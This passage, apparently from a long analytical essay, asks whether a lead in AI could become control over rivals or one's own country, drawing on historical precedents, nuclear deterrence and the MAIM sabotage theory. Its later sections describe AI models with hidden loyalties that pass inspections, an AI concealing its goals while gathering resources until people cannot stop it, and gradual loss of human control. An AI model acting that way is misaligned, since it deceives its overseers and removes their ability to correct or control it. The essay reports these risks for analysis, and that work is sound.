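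A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, which AI developers call distillation. It sends the leader's model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives the follower worked examples of skills that the leader had to develop by expensive trial and error. The leader can prevent this by keeping its model internal, or make it harder by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts. Distillation passes on only what the leader's model can already do, so a company that did nothing else would stay behind, though perhaps only by a few months.

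A rival that stole the leading model's weights would close the whole gap at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model of that size would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over six hours. If the company capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about 26 days, giving it that long to notice. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and wouldn't automatically get the staff, data and experiments needed to build the next one. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI report that they have tightened security around their most capable models.

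### What widens a gap

The leaders have far more money for chips. According to The Next Web's figures from the Stanford report, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out state spending, so the ratio for total investment is probably lower. Chinese developers also face American export controls on advanced chips. They have still stayed within months of the frontier, which suggests that extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns in the quality of a single model. It may help more in research, where a company with ten times the chips can test many more ideas and run many more AI systems as researchers.

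A developer with better models can earn more revenue, which gives it more resources than its rivals. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue brings in further investment. It also predicts that closed developers will pull ahead where they can train models directly on user feedback. People who run a downloaded open model at home don't send its developer this feedback. This is a small real-world version of Sytsma's flywheel, though nobody has published a good measurement of its strength.

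Companies can also keep their best models for themselves. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was, in OpenAI's words, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". When that effort began on 1 September, OpenAI had not yet released even Astra broadly, though it said it would soon. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Astra's strongest hacking abilities would go first to trusted testers. Outsiders can't distill an internal model, but its developer can use it to speed up the next round of research, as METR's estimates suggest Anthropic is already doing.

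### A few firms or one?

The economics of the market favour large companies. Training a frontier model is expensive, but serving another customer with it costs little, so a company with more customers can spread the fixed cost more thinly. How many companies can survive depends on the size of that cost compared with the market. Suppose a monopolist would earn $100 billion a year before paying for development. In a standard textbook model (Cournot competition with linear demand), each of n identical firms would then earn

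400 / (n + 1)² billion dollars.

In a hypothetical AI market, three firms would each earn $25 billion a year before development costs, and five would each earn about $11 billion. If development costs each firm $10 billion a year, the market can support five firms. At $20 billion it can support three, and at $50 billion only one. Rising training costs could therefore lead to a monopoly without any intelligence explosion, if they grew much faster than the market.

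The leaders are not close to pulling away yet. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and many more of open ones. Customers can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code, so a company can lose them quickly if it falls behind and win them back if it catches up. Easy switching also pushes prices down, which makes it harder for weaker companies to recover their fixed costs. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, at 60% of the price. Customers who need the best model pay extra for it, and everyone else has alternatives. The market could shrink to two or three companies, but customers and governments would still have a choice.

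### What public scores can miss

If the leading companies release their models four months after finishing them and followers release theirs after one month, a public lag of three months means a real lag of six. The followers' delay matters as much as the leaders', and outsiders rarely know either. Google took part in neither announcement of the twin discoveries. The discoveries are reassuring about the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but they don't show how far ahead both are of Moonshot or Amazon.

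Scores also bunch together as tests become too easy. If one model gets 98% of the questions right and another gets 96%, the gap is only two points, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. For an agent that has to complete a hundred steps without an error, 98% reliability per step gives a 13% chance of success and 96% gives less than 2%. This may explain some of the apparent convergence between American and Chinese models. The Stanford report warns of growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks.

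A steady lag in months doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the ratio of the leaders' capabilities to the followers' can still grow rapidly. If the closed models' doubling time in Mozilla's figures fell from 5.5 months to two and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the leaders could complete tasks about 4.6 times as long as the followers could, up from 1.74 times. With a doubling time of two weeks, the ratio would be in the hundreds. METR's evidence of faster research at Anthropic dates from October 2026, so the effect of that speedup on the gap between released models may not be visible before 2027.

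## How would better AI become control over a country, or over other countries?

Whoever leads in AI gets better programs, plans and designs. To rule others, they also have to make people obey or take away their ability to resist, and people who argue that the winner takes all often skip this step. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, supposes that the United States or China has built AGI and concludes that geopolitical dominance would not automatically follow. The state would have to find valuable tasks that its AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this could sometimes be unworkable.

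CNAS lists five mechanisms by which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of the other four. A country that loses control of its AI, or whose society breaks down under the strain, could end up weaker because it built AGI first.

Bostrom was more confident that ability would turn into power. In *Superintelligence* he listed six things an AI might do far better than people: improve itself, plan, manipulate people, hack, invent and earn money. He thought an AI good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five.

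### Routes between states

Cyber operations are probably the fastest route, since most of the work happens inside computers. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking that could cripple much of an adversary's military. The attacker would also need a way into networks that the target may have cut off from the internet, and armed forces ready to exploit the disruption before it ends. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack worked, but Ukraine switched to other links and the assault on Kyiv failed. A superhuman attacker might hit every network at once and keep hitting them, and nobody knows how well a country could function under such an attack. The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 might also let an attacker break a rival's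 codes and read its secrets, but that would leave the rival's army intact.

New weapons need materials, factories, test sites and trained crews. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories producing billions of drones, as well as kinds of weapon that nobody has thought of yet. The United States is far from that, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. To mass-produce autonomous drones, it would have to expand manufacturing enormously and replace Chinese components, for which no substitutes exist yet. To use the drones well, the military would also have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply chains. Unless the United States developed substitutes years in advance, it would depend on China, its main rival, for the parts to build these weapons.

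Numbers matter a great deal in this kind of fighting. In a classic model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, where every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon,

strength of a force = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)².

A country with a third as many drones as its opponent therefore needs each drone to be nine times as effective to match it. Better AI might make them that effective, but a rival with slightly worse AI and many more factories could still win. The model ignores surprise, terrain and defences, so it is only a rough guide.

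A country with better AI would still need accurate information to plan well, and people or machines to carry out the plan. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven software in its 2026 war against Iran. Steckler finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes but brought no strategic success. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Today's military systems mostly help people process data, so the war is weak evidence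 about what a superhuman strategist could do, though even that strategist would need accurate records to make a good plan.

Economic dependence gives leverage only if the dependent country has no alternative and can't cope without what it imports. In 2021 Russia supplied more than 40% of the European Union's imported gas. When it cut deliveries the next year, prices soared, but European governments found other suppliers and kept arming Ukraine. If the United States cut a country off from American AI today, the damage would be limited, because few hospitals, power grids or armies rely on frontier models. Davidson expects this to change. In the interview *Tom Davidson*, he told Selcuk Gultasli that the United States might come to control nearly all of the most powerful AI. Access to it could then matter as much to national security as access to highly talented people does now. A country that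 lost access would in effect lose its best scientists and planners overnight, though it could fall back on open models if they were still only a few months behind the best ones.

Persuasion needs an audience that is willing to listen, and works best if rivals can't answer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but the participants had agreed to talk, and the AI was arguing against falsehoods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own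 interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events. If they are right about forecasting, the planning route would be limited too. A government that controls its country's media would find it much easier to persuade its own citizens than a rival's.

A leader could combine these routes, for example by disabling an opponent's communications just before a drone attack. It would still need the drones.

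### The Gulf War argument

Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a lead doesn't have to be enormous to be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and by his account the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 of its troops killed and 31 tanks lost. Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 troops killed and lost over 3,000 tanks.

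Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much. At that rate, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a lead that size rarely decides a war. He thought a lead of months might still be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in that time.

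The coalition had other advantages besides technology. Its aircraft bombed the Iraqi army for 38 days before the ground attack, and the open desert offered few places to hide. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, estimated that Iraq had about 336,000 troops in the area when the bombing began and 200,000 to 222,000 when the ground war started. The coalition had well over half a million troops from more than 30 countries, so it probably outnumbered the army it defeated. Iraq had also given the coalition more than five months to bring in those troops.

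In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle concluded that new American technology was so deadly in the Gulf War because the Iraqis made mistakes that exposed them to it. American marines with tanks designed in the 1960s also broke through with very few losses, which advanced tanks can't explain. Many Iraqi units had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and didn't stop shells. Some had posted no lookouts. In computer simulations Biddle drew on of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided such mistakes, and also if the Americans lacked their most advanced equipment. A lead in AI might widen the gap in skill as well as technology, since AI could help train crews and plan battles, but a competent opponent would be much harder to defeat than Iraq was.

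Even this victory left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. The coalition had set out to free Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush chose not to march on Baghdad. In 2003 his son sent an army that took the city in about three weeks, but American troops then fought insurgents for most of the next eight years.

The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At 20 per 1,000, Iraq's roughly 25 million people would have required 500,000, and China's 1.4 billion would require 28 million. The number needed falls when local people cooperate. Around 1900, Britain held India, which had nearly 300 million inhabitants, with about 75,000 British soldiers and roughly twice as many Indian ones.

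Colonial history is the best evidence that a technological lead can become rule over other countries. As CNAS (2023) recounts, European states turned their industrial strength into military power and by 1914 occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. But this took generations, and several rival empires divided the territory. Empires also used local recruits, such as Britain's Indian soldiers, many of whom mutinied in 1857. Aschenbrenner envisions millions of AI-controlled police robots in that role. They wouldn't mutiny, but somebody would have to build them first. A leader might instead avoid occupation and rule by threats. That works only if it can carry out the threats with little loss to itself and its targets can't retaliate.

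### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The coalition's troops had years to practise with their best weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. The M1 Abrams tank had entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983. Several scholars think that this slow adoption, more than invention, determines which countries become powerful.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the economic case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding thinks this was because American engineers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses using computers more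 widely.

Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) applies similar reasoning to armies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving, has many uses, and helps most when other things change along with it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt the factories so that each machine had its own motor.

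Military electrification was just as slow. Inventors had produced the electric dynamo by 1871 and the steam turbine generator by 1884, but armed forces were still extending their use of electricity between the world wars. Over the whole period, they used it for radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns, among other things. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it couldn't take full advantage of electricity because its civilian electrical industry was weak. It took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

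Slow adoption doesn't necessarily help the countries that are behind. Ding and Dafoe argue that countries with a strong industrial base in a general-purpose technology gain the most from it over a long period. Other scholars had expected such technologies to spread quickly and narrow military gaps. Ding and Dafoe's theory counts against a sudden takeover but is compatible with a military advantage that lasts for decades.

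This does not clearly favour either the United States or China. JPMorganChase describes the United States as focusing on the most advanced models and hardware, and China as focusing on rapid adoption, cheap "good enough" models and exports. Suppose the American AI makes a military unit ten times as effective but only 5% of units use it, while the Chinese AI makes a unit three times as effective and half of units use it. The average American unit is then 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45 times as effective as before, and the average Chinese unit 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 times. The country with the weaker AI could therefore gain more by using it more widely, although these numbers are invented.

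A Foreign Affairs article of December 2026 by Jim Mitre, a defence analyst, takes up the same problem. RealClearPolitics' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) describes it as being about "America's struggle to convert tech breakthroughs into a real lead". An earlier RAND paper by Mitre and Joel Predd, as Longterm Wiki summarises it, lists "wonder weapons" as a separate problem from systemic shifts in power. A single weapon that worked immediately would give its owner an advantage without any slow reorganisation of the army or the economy. Superintelligence might produce something like electricity or something like the atomic bomb, and Ding and Dafoe's theory is only about electricity.

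Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from changing how organisations work, which is much slower. One reply is that an AI able to do a whole job, including reorganising an army, would remove many of these delays. Steckler gives this reply some support, since he expects a total war with a rival such as China to lower most of the barriers to military AI. But he thinks some technical and industrial problems would remain, and that the war might be over before the United States had adapted.

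Slow adoption also gives rivals time to copy. According to Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, adversaries can extract abilities from the public models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaking into the systems themselves. If an army needs five years to adopt a new model and its rival gets an equally good one after six months, the army will be only a tenth of the way through adoption when the rival gets its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, therefore doubt that any single step in capability would bring a decisive advantage. If AI progress were measured in levels, an AI at level 30 might defeat a country with AI at level 15 but not one with AI at level 29. They call the question open because a fast enough intelligence explosion could produce a decisive gap.

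### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a wonder weapon in the hands of one country is the atomic bomb between July 1945, when the United States first tested it, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union did. The American stockpile grew slowly at first, according to figures that the US government has since declassified:

| End of year | American nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 |
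| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Even these figures overstate what the United States could have done at short notice. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the early bombs were stored in pieces and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 the Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

American leaders tried to take advantage of their monopoly on atomic bombs. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviet Union more accommodating at a conference in London in September 1945, but the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing important. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and give up its own bombs once inspections were in place, but the Soviet Union refused. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President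 Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade after almost a year, during which the United States and Britain supplied the city by air.

The bomb may have made Soviet leaders more cautious. For instance, they didn't shoot down the planes supplying West Berlin. Western European governments also felt safer under American protection. But the American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe, or the communists from winning the civil war in China.

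The United States didn't go further partly because the bomb would probably not have won a war by itself. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States had also shrunk its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million and had little prospect of occupying Russia. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. But most Americans did not want another war, and Truman had moral objections to using the bomb again.

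The US government also thought it had more time. On 1 July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks after that estimate.

A lead in AI could be more useful in several ways than the American monopoly on atomic bombs was. Atomic bombs can only destroy, while AI could also spy, govern, design weapons and run factories. The United States had to produce plutonium and enriched uranium slowly for each bomb, but a government could copy an AI in hours onto any chips it had. If AI made it possible to disarm a rival without killing millions of people, a government might have fewer moral objections to doing so. It might also have a better idea than the United States did of how close its rivals were to catching up.

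Other differences make AI less useful than the bomb was. The Soviet Union stole plans for the bomb but still had to build reactors and enrichment plants, whereas a rival that steals an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. One test in the desert proved that the bomb worked, but a government might not be sure that its AI could disable an opponent's forces until it tried. And a country that used AI this way could face nuclear retaliation, which no other country was able to threaten in 1945.

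### Taking over one's own country

Someone seizing their own country faces fewer physical obstacles than a foreign conqueror, because the army, the police and the tax offices are already in place. But would-be dictators usually lack enough people willing to help. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly, and lawmakers got into parliament and voted the decree down within hours.

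*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, describes how AI could remove this obstacle. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal to him personally. He could do this openly and gradually, with each step looking like a gain in efficiency. He could then cancel an election without needing anyone's cooperation.

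AI could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to secretly serve them while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The army might eventually put those successors in charge of its weapons without knowing whom they served. The plotters would have to keep the loyalty hidden through every inspection and wait until the government had given the AI real power.

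Exclusive access to the most powerful AI is a more direct route to control. If only a few people at a leading company or in a government could use it, they could have millions of copies working on strategy, hacking and weapons before anyone else knew what it could do. In his interview with Gultasli, Davidson warns that if companies keep their best AI internal, a few hundred or a few thousand people could end up controlling an enormously powerful technology.

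Davidson also explains why the human chain of command spreads power. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and officials can question or delay a doubtful instruction. If a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real people are less independent than this, because they watch what others do and fear punishment. But 1,000 copies of one AI are hardly independent at all. Given an illegal order, they will probably all obey or all refuse, depending on whether developers trained the AI to obey every order or trained it well to refuse illegal ones.

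Aschenbrenner saw the same danger in dictatorships, where a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force would free a ruler from the risk of coups and popular rebellions, which have ended many past dictatorships. In a democracy, slow institutions add to the problem. Davidson says that if AI makes events move ten times faster, a government that takes one day to decide will fall as far behind as one that takes ten days now, and it will be tempting to give one leader the power to act quickly.

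None of this works until AI controls the relevant weapons and offices. Steckler finds that American military AI is still mostly narrow tools that assist people, and that even drones need a pilot for much of what they do. Anyone trying to seize power today would still need thousands of human helpers.

A company that wanted to take over a country would also face a government with far more armed force. *Will there be an AI hegemon* interprets Anthropic's recent disputes with the American government as the state defending its power against a company that might outgrow it. The essayist takes Anthropic's success in those disputes as a sign that being indispensable already gives a company some protection, and thinks that the company's potential opponents are still stronger together than it is, but that this could change before they unite. But refusing a government's demands is far from ruling the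 country, and the government could respond by seizing the company's data centres.

### When the AI is the winner

All these plans assume that the AI does what its owners want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody gains a decisive advantage from an AI they can't control. A fast intelligence explosion offers the best chance of a large lead, but it also leaves less time to find out whether each new system is safe, so a single winner is less likely to be human.

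An AI with goals of its own would need factories, weapons, money, and people or machines to act for it, just as a human conqueror would. Bostrom suggested that it might hide its intentions while gathering these resources, and act openly only when people could no longer stop it. It could earn money online, pay people who didn't know whom they were working for, or wait. If governments and companies believe they are in a race, they will have strong reasons to put their best AI in charge of research, production and defence, which would give it most of what it needed to replace them.

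A human coup could make this easier. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the Forethought report, argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with that power and can't easily use other people to control it. A dictator who uses AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders also removes the people who might notice if the AI stopped obeying him. The same commenter adds that if the AI did hand power back to the plotter, that would be some evidence that its developers had succeeded in making it obedient.

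People could also lose control without any person or AI plotting to take it. In a scenario that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call gradual takeover, each AI does what its user intends, but competition pushes companies and governments to leave more and more decisions to AI. Generals who insist on approving every move lose to those who don't, and firms with human managers lose to faster firms without them. Each has a good reason to give up a little more control, until the economy and the armed forces no longer respond to what people want.

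## Would nuclear weapons or sabotage by rivals stop the leader?

A country with much worse AI than its rival can still refuse the rival's demands if, even after a nuclear attack, it could destroy the rival's cities with its own nuclear weapons. Nuclear strategists call this second-strike capability. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) point out in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still struggles to get either country to do what it wants, largely because both have nuclear weapons.

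Nuclear weapons protect only what their owner values enough to risk a nuclear war over. No government would destroy itself over lost export markets, so a leader that simply outgrew everyone, as in Davidson's argument, might never give its rivals a reason to use them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many others rely on an ally's. A leader might therefore dominate much of the world without becoming a singleton, because a few countries stayed out of its reach.

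### What the leader would have to defeat

To escape retaliation, the leader could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, block the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would have to stop every weapon in one of these ways, within minutes or hours.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is huge and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, from sensors that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its boats in guarded waters near home. Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between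 the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. So a defender can fall behind for years, although the United States never came close to being able to destroy all the Soviet boats at once.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and keep moving. AI could search satellite images for them much faster than human analysts can. But a truck that drives at speed v for a time t after the last sighting could be anywhere in a circle of area

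π(vt)².

A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for half an hour after being spotted could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. Doubling its speed quadruples that area, though roads and terrain make the real area smaller. Faster image analysis shortens the delay between spotting the truck and striking it. But that delay also includes the flight time of the attacker's missile, which AI does little to shorten unless the missile can change its target on the way. The defender can also build cheap decoys or cover roads with netting, so it doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's.

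Cutting off the order to fire might be easier, since hacking is among AI's greatest strengths. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and any nuclear power's network probably has flaws. But some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and armed forces keep several independent ways of sending orders. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because the defender might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a nuclear war. Even blocking every order might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the country appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

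Missile defence has to track warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. Winter-Levy put the cost of an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but the attacker can add decoys for less than the defender pays for interceptors. Iran's missile and drone attacks in 2026 show how large numbers can wear down a good defence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts more than 4,400 drone attacks and 1,300 missiles, which damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures and pieces of equipment. It considers this strategy viable even if only 10 to 20% of the drones survive. Long-range missiles are much faster than drones, and a nuclear attacker would need far fewer hits.

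### Why stopping 98% may not be enough

Suppose a rival would launch 200 warheads in reply to an attack, and the leader can stop 98% of them. Four still arrive. If each warhead has an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that none does is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%.

For a 90% chance of losing no cities, the leader would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each warhead. This assumes that failures are independent, which they would not be, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all of them. An average of four warheads getting through could mean that about four get through in most attacks, or that there is a 90% chance that none do and a 10% chance that 40 do. The leader could not find out beforehand which of these risks it was taking.

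Several imperfect defences can together be effective. If an attacker destroyed 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal, about the size of China's, and then intercepted 90% of the remaining warheads, three would arrive. Experts disagree about whether that would be enough to deter an attack. Glaser estimates in *The End of MAD* that it takes tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons to inflict damage that could destroy a society. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.) Three warheads are far fewer than that, although they could kill millions of people.

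Many academics think that no leader would accept the loss of even a few cities, so an attacker gains little by destroying 90% of an arsenal instead of 50%. American policy has long been based on the view that the difference matters, because losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. A president who took this view might attack without being certain of success, especially if he thought the other side would otherwise dominate. AI could raise the percentage of warheads stopped, but how many cities a leader would risk depends on politics and psychology.

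### How a large AI lead could break deterrence

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried than Winter-Levy and Lalwani. In his longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible form of such a strike. On an ordinary day, most of a country's nuclear weapons are in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons that the attacker already knows about, and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea, so the attacker has far less to find than in a crisis. But a country that sees a rival pulling ahead can send more of its submarines and trucks out of their bases, and an attacker may have to disarm the country's nuclear-armed allies at the same time.

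Pimpale expects AI to be able to automate much of software and design work in the mid-2030s. The forecasts that followed METR's report on Anthropic would put that date years earlier. They would not similarly speed up the arrival of the sensors, interceptors and missiles, which still have to be built.

The political scientist James Fearon takes the opposite side in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises his argument as saying that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat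 them. This is a fair warning against considering only the methods we know, but it assumes a gap as wide as the one between people and gorillas. A rival whose AI is only a few months behind may never face such a gap.

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether the leader gains its advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If the leader filled the oceans with sensors or built thousands of interceptors, rivals would see it and have years to respond. Software that finds submarines in data the leader already collects would be much harder to notice. A sudden breakthrough of that kind is the most plausible way for AI to defeat a nuclear arsenal. The president would still have to trust a system that nobody had tested in war enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly this way between 1945 and 1949, when no other country could retaliate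 with nuclear weapons.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that AGI won't let its owner rule the other nuclear powers if deterrence stays intact. If AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger, including the owner, because rivals who expect to lose their protection have a reason to act first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* bases a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that reason to act first. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and the expectation of sabotage discourages everyone from making one.

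The argument's premise is that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals. The rivals can't rely on its promises, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. They could also act to stop it, because advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips. They would probably start with espionage and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies, and in the worst case to a wider war. The early steps give the target a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe.

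*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as what will happen by default and as something governments should maintain. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy assessed the prediction in December 2025, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, and if it succeeds, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as predicted.

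The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. The table draws on Wildeford and Delaney's comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
| Can rivals see it? | Satellites and radar detect launches | Much of the progress is in software |
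| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's cities | Damages the project, perhaps only for a time |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM, a policy of prevention, by the standards of retaliation. For example, they argue that MAIM can deter even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

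*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds two other precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against North Korea's. The record is mixed, since North Korea built its bombs anyway. Germany and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, but decided against it. China and the United States are now both nuclear powers, so an attack on either country's data centres would be riskier than any of these operations.

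### When would a state strike?

A government that is considering a strike has to compare the danger from the rival's project with the danger from attacking it. Let p be the chance, as the government sees it, that the project will give the rival dominance, and L the loss that this would bring. If a strike would certainly end the project, it is worthwhile when

p × L > C + r × R.

Here C is the direct loss from the strike, r is the chance of retaliation and R is the loss from retaliation. As an invented example, suppose L is 100, C is 2, r is 20% and R is 80. The right side is 2 + 16 = 18, so the government should strike if it thinks p is above 18%. If the strike would only halve the rival's chance of dominance, p would have to be above 36%. A real government would also consider whether it could wait a month and learn more.

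Covert sabotage has a low C and a low r, so a government would probably try it long before using missiles. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack discourage a strike in two ways. A government that trusts its own arsenal will think p is low, because better AI alone won't let the rival dominate it. If the rival has such an arsenal too, R is enormous. But if a government believes the rival's AI will soon make the government's nuclear weapons useless, p rises sharply, and the government has a reason to act while they still work.

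### Seeing the project and drawing the line

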